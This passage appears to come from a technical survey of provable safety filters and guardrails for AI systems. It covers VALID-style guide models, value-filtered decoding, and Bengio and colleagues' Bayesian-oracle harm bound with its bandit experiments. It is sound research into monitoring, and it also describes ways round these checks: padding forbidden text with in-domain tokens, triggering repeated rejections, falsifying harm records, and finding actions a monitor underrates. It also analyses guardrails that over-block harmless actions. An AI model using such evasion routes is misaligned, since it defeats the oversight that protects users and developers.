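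This works well for copyright because a model that has never seen a text is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. If the safe model gives each token of a 500-token passage a probability of 1%, it writes the passage with probability 10^-1000, and an allowance of 100 bits hardly matters. The method works less well for a forbidden topic because there are many ways to write about it. The safe model also receives the prompt, so if a user pastes in a protected text and asks for a copy, it will probably comply, and the bound then permits the other model to do so too.

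The number of retries also needs a limit. If the system keeps sampling until it accepts a response, the largest density ratio can exceed the threshold, as it does for the clipped policy in conformal policy control. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) gives the allowance as about k + log₂(1/ν) bits, where ν is the probability that a sample passes. An attacker could therefore weaken the guarantee by finding prompts that cause many rejections. VALID avoids this by abstaining after T attempts.

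*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026), a more recent copyright method, again lets the allowance grow with length. It mixes the next-token probabilities of a risky model and a safe one, and gives each response a total divergence budget of k times its maximum length. The smallest budget tested was 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats for 200 tokens. The standard version limits the KL divergence. In a variant that limits every density ratio, a budget of 20 nats allows a response to be up to e^20, or about 490 million, times as likely as under the safe model. In practice, the method still closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one.

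Using a fixed threshold of c bits in VALID would give a real bound on the harm rate for every prompt:

harm rate ≤ T · 2^c · G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of forbidden text of any length. With c = 10 and T = 1, three million harmless samples from the guide would certify a harm rate of about 0.1%, even against an attacker. That is a large labelling job but a possible one.

However, this makes the system reject more good long answers. In the illustration where the ratio doubles with each in-domain token, a ten-bit threshold rejects every answer longer than ten tokens. Over 500 tokens, a ten-bit threshold again lets L's probability exceed the guide's by an average of only 1.4% per token, even though only L is given the question.

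This limitation applies even to a perfect guide. Suppose users ask M questions that have no correct answers in common. The guide has to divide its probability among the M sets of correct answers, so the system's average success rate is at most T·2^c/M. With c = 10 and T = 1, it could correctly answer at most about 1% of 100,000 such questions. Answering all of them would require T·2^c to be at least 100,000, and certifying a harm rate of 0.1% would then take at least 300 million harmless guide samples. Testing each of the 100,000 questions separately would take as many samples, but the guide's certificate would also cover every other prompt.

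### What the guide cannot judge

One of several limitations Emde and colleagues list is that the guide doesn't receive the prompt, so it cannot detect when a reasonable sentence answers the wrong question. "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to someone who asks how often to file a return, but not to someone who asks how often to shower. Training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer would reduce this problem.

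The guide also captures little of the meaning of text and may give similar probabilities to sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can probably keep a model off certain topics but not align it. A medical chatbot that recommends forty tablets instead of two is still on topic, so a low cap on the probability of tax advice provides no evidence that its medical advice is safe.

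An attacker might also ask the model to begin with a string that the guide considers likely and then continue with forbidden content. Emde and colleagues reply that the attacker cannot see the guide's probabilities, and that a guide with no knowledge of bombs is very unlikely to assign much probability to coherent instructions for making one. But padding still helps the attacker, because the threshold rises with the length of the response. With k = 2 in the illustration, the threshold allows two bits per token. Each in-domain token uses only one bit, while each off-topic token uses 3.3. A forbidden passage of 100 tokens therefore passes if the response also contains at least 133 tokens of ordinary in-domain text.

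Finally, the system needs a separate guide for each domain and may have to generate several responses per prompt. The guide takes little compute compared with the large model. Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight H100 processors.

### Bounding the safe responses lost

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters text one token at a time. It defines the value of an unfinished response as the probability that the response will be safe if the base policy completes it. The filter allows only tokens that keep this value at or above a threshold c, and it preserves the base policy's relative probabilities among those tokens.

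Their closed-form bound concerns the safe responses that the filter disturbs:

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ [c/(1 − c)] · average of (1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability that the base policy responds safely to a given prompt, and the average is over the prompts of safe responses. The paper proves this with martingale theory, but a simple count gives the same result. For one prompt, stop each response at the first point where its value falls below c. Of the responses that reach such a point, a share of less than c would have ended safely. The harmful ones have a total probability of at most 1 − p, so the safe ones have at most (1 − p)·c/(1 − c). Dividing by p gives the share of all safe responses.

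If the base policy responds safely to every prompt 99% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.9 disturbs at most about 9%. Neither the vocabulary size nor the length appears in the bound.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that a harm filter with exact values keeps the probability of a safe response at or above c, provided that some token always passes. Such a filter would in fact never complete a harmful response, because a finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is harmful. Exact values therefore amount to a perfect harm classifier, which nobody has.

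In practice, a small network estimates the value from the language model's internal activations, so neither result is guaranteed. Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose c so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of safe responses on average, however poor the estimates are. The method does not guarantee a similar limit on harm. If every token the program samples falls below the threshold, the program uses the one with the highest estimated value.

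On three datasets, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%, 76% to 93.5% and 86% to 92.5%, with settings that allowed it to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe responses, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses as harmless or harmful and also supplied the labels for training the value network. The conformal guarantee is calibrated only on safe responses, so it would hold even if the network gave every harmful response a high value.

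## A Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

VALID evaluates a response by how likely its text is, but the harm a response does depends on the world. "Take two tablets" can be good or deadly advice, depending on the tablets. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action of an AI system (for a language model, each response) against many competing theories of how the world works, just before the system takes it. The check blocks the action if any theory that is still plausible gives it a high probability of harm.

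### A committee of theories

Here, a theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations, and a probability of harm to any action in any context. The class of theories can be countably infinite. The proof assumes that one of them, the true theory τ*, generated the data. Each theory τ has a prior probability P(τ). By Bayes' rule, its posterior probability is proportional to P(τ) times the probability that τ assigned to the data.

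Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. If nine of ten experts put the risk of an action at zero and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 50%, the average is only 5%. The highest estimate is never below the true risk, because one of the experts is right. But in a rich class of theories, for almost any action, some theory predicts disaster, so the check has to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

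### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so W is large when the evidence has been misleading. Suppose the true theory says a coin is fair, and a rival theory gives heads a probability of 90%. Each theory has a prior of 50%, so W starts at 2. Heads lowers the true theory's posterior to 36% and raises W to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 83% and lowers W to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average value of W after the flip is still 2.

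In general, an observation z changes W to

Σ_j P(τ_j)·P_j(z) / [P(τ*)·P*(z)],

where P_j(z) is the probability of z under theory τ_j and P*(z) its probability under the true theory. Since z occurs with probability P*(z), that factor cancels in the average. The probabilities under each theory add up to 1, so what remains is at most 1/P(τ*), the old value of W. This holds at every step, even if the observations depend on each other or on the agent's earlier actions.

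Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a non-negative quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If W were a share price and this were false, an investor could make money on average by buying now and selling at that level. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

posterior of τ* ≥ δ · P(τ*) at all times.

This bound can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation probability δ, a rival predicts it with certainty, and the two agree on everything afterwards. If the true theory's prior is small, then with probability δ that observation occurs and the theory's posterior falls to about δ times its prior and never recovers.

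### The weak bound and the sharper one

Write harm(τ) for the probability of harm that theory τ gives the proposed action. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weak bound holds:

harm(τ*) ≤ max over τ of [posterior(τ) · harm(τ)] / [δ · P(τ*)].

The true theory τ* is one of the candidates in the maximum, and its term is at least harm(τ*) because its posterior is at least δ·P(τ*).

The denominator makes this bound nearly useless. Under a description-length prior, as in PAC-Bayes bounds, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. With δ = 0.01, the denominator then multiplies the numerator by about 10^32. The bound stays above 1, and therefore vacuous, until every theory that predicts certain harm has a posterior below 8 × 10^-33. Even if the true theory has a posterior of 1 and gives the action a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, the bound is about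 10^23.

The sharper bound avoids this multiplication. Rank the theories by posterior, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories above it. The theories that pass form the plausible set. If α < δ·P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in this set, so

harm(τ*) ≤ the highest harm(τ) in the plausible set.

The proof is short: the combined posterior never exceeds 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least α passes.

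The table shows four theories and the ratio that decides whether each one stays.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior divided by combined posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 0.33 |
| C | 8% | 40% | 0.08 |
| D | 2% | 90% | 0.02 |

With α = 0.1, only A and B count and the bound is 2%. The bound rises to 40% with α = 0.05 and 90% with α = 0.01. The average over all four is 5.7%, which would be far too low if C were true.

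In the 100-bit example, α has to be below 8 × 10^-33, so the bound gives full weight to a theory that predicts disaster until the theory's posterior is about that small. The posterior may fall that far quickly if the theories disagree about ordinary observations. If each observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under a rival with the same prior, 107 observations are enough to rule out the rival. A rival is harder to rule out if it agrees with the true theory about everything seen so far.

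For independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) data, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result that doesn't need α. Given enough data, they take the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, and the harm probability under that theory is at least the true one. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that learns as it acts does not produce i.i.d. data.

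### What replaces the number of actions

The bound does not depend on the number of actions because it can fail only if the true theory drops out of the plausible set, and that depends only on the data. As long as the true theory stays in the set, the bound holds for every possible action at once, whether there are ten or 10^2500. The system checks only the action that the agent proposes. Unlike a marginal guarantee, the bound still holds if the agent picks its action after seeing the bounds, or if an attacker writes the prompt, provided that the theories take the prompt into account.

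The prior probability of the true theory takes the place of K. Nobody knows this probability, so choosing α means guessing how complicated the true theory is. With δ = 1%, setting α to one in a million covers only true theories with a prior above 1 in 10,000, which allows descriptions of at most about 13 bits. Reducing δ lowers α much less than allowing for more complicated theories does. Going from 1% to one in a million lowers α by a factor of 10^4, the same as adding 13 bits to the theory's description.

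If the developer blocks every action whose bound exceeds C, an action that passes causes harm with probability at most C + δ. These small risks can still add up to a large one over many actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also points out that many answers that pass individually could combine into a larger harm, and it has to assume separately that this does not happen.

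### Experiments with an exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten actions, each described by ten random bits. An action's average reward is the number of positions where both its bits and a hidden ten-bit string have a 1, and the actual reward varies around this average with a variance of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible strings, all with equal priors, so it can compute the posterior exactly. Any reward above a fixed limit makes the bandit explode and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 25 steps. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best action, so pursuing high reward conflicts directly with safety.

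They ran 10,000 episodes with each of several checks. With α close to 1, the sharper bound rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α in between, it did about as well as a check that used the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the opposite. The simpler rule for independent data was also very cautious.

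An ideal check with access to the hidden string allowed almost no explosions when C was small, but many at C = 0.1. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of an explosion.

With 1,024 theories, the theorem guarantees that the bound is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative and so guarantees nothing once α reaches 0.001. In practice, the bound was high enough much more often than that. But at large α, it did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. Large values of α therefore give little protection against the more dangerous actions.

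### If the true theory is missing

The safety guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the class of theories contains the true one. Suppose a coin is fair but the only two theories give heads a probability of 60% and 40%. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior then never converges, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. If only the 40% theory predicts harm from some action, the check will sometimes approve that action with near-total confidence.

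Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend realizability by letting theories be computer programs of any length. This class would include every known scientific model under the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any effective calculation. The true theory therefore plausibly has a nonzero prior, but that prior could be extremely small. A theory that covers the particular people, computers and institutions an agent deals with might take a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, in which case α would have to be below 2^-8,000,000,000.

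Work on controlling physical systems suggests a weaker requirement. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) notes that safety can hold even when the true model is missing from the set of models, provided the set is pessimistic enough. *LBA-CBF* (2026) requires only one plausible model that is no more optimistic than the truth, and one such theory is also enough for the maximum in the sharper bound. But Ville's inequality limits the loss of posterior probability only for the theory that generated the data. A pessimistic theory that is wrong about ordinary observations will lose its posterior probability and drop out of the maximum. Bengio and colleagues hope for bounds based on partial theories, which would describe only what could go wrong with a given action, and list this as an open problem.

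### Harm as each theory defines it

The developer doesn't have to write down a rule for harm, but the data must contain information about harm. In one theory, the harm variable may mean that harm occurred, and in another, that somebody recorded harm. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of data favours the first. If an agent falsifies a record, the evidence will shift towards the second.

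Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the check can block the first attempt, but only if that theory predicts in advance that the action would be tampering.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to the developer. They remark that a definition that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They propose expressing the event in ordinary language and letting the posterior cover several interpretations.

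### Computing the posterior

Nobody can compute exact posteriors over all programs. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the 2024 paper, acknowledges in a forum post with the same title that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. The authors suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the approximation should become more accurate with more computing power. An agent might still learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

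The plausible set is harder to approximate than the posterior. In the 100-bit example, finding a theory with a posterior of 8 × 10^-33 by random sampling would take about 10^32 draws. The number of theories affects the statistics only through the prior, but it makes the search for the most pessimistic theory enormous.

LawZero, a Montreal organisation that Bengio co-leads, is developing the approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which predicts without pursuing goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

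*Safety from Honesty* proposes withholding an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. This prediction averages over theories, so a correct minority of theories can again be outweighed. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore state their guarantee relative to the posterior, not the true world. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by R·C, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. They acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

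They give the example of a disaster that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each with a probability of 1%. If the errors were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10^-20000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise one form of manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail weaker than the system it checks cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted system if the guardrail were equally capable. LawZero partly accepts this point in its later design, which lets developers build an agent around the predictor itself, using explicit code they can audit.

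### Caution that blocks almost everything

A theory can match the true one except for claiming that one particular action causes a disaster. If this exception takes k extra bits to describe, the theory has about 2^-k times the prior of the true one. Both make the same predictions until someone takes the action, so no evidence before then reduces this ratio. In the 100-bit example, once the true theory has nearly all the posterior, every exception of up to 106 bits remains plausible. That is about 13 characters of text, which is enough to single out a great many harmless actions. The check would block them all forever. Cohen and colleagues' argument about imitation relies on the same kind of theory, which fits all past data but makes different predictions once a new event occurs.

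A better guardrail could reduce this problem, but some overcaution may be unavoidable. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks a policy, any computable guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The theorem does not show how often a guard would block permissible outputs in practice.

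Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a version of this idea. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but initially believes that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its expected value drops too low, the mentor, a trusted person or system, takes over so that the agent doesn't have to stop. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, to show the agent good strategies.

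Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. The true environment must still have a nonzero prior, but their performance bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/P(τ*), which is 69 for a 100-bit environment. They also prove that the agent's own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. This second guarantee doesn't cover harms that are complicated to describe or kinds of harm a mentor has already caused. The mentor also has to keep taking over for a long time. With their schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, random takeovers alone would account for about 70% of steps after a million steps and about 4% after 10^12.
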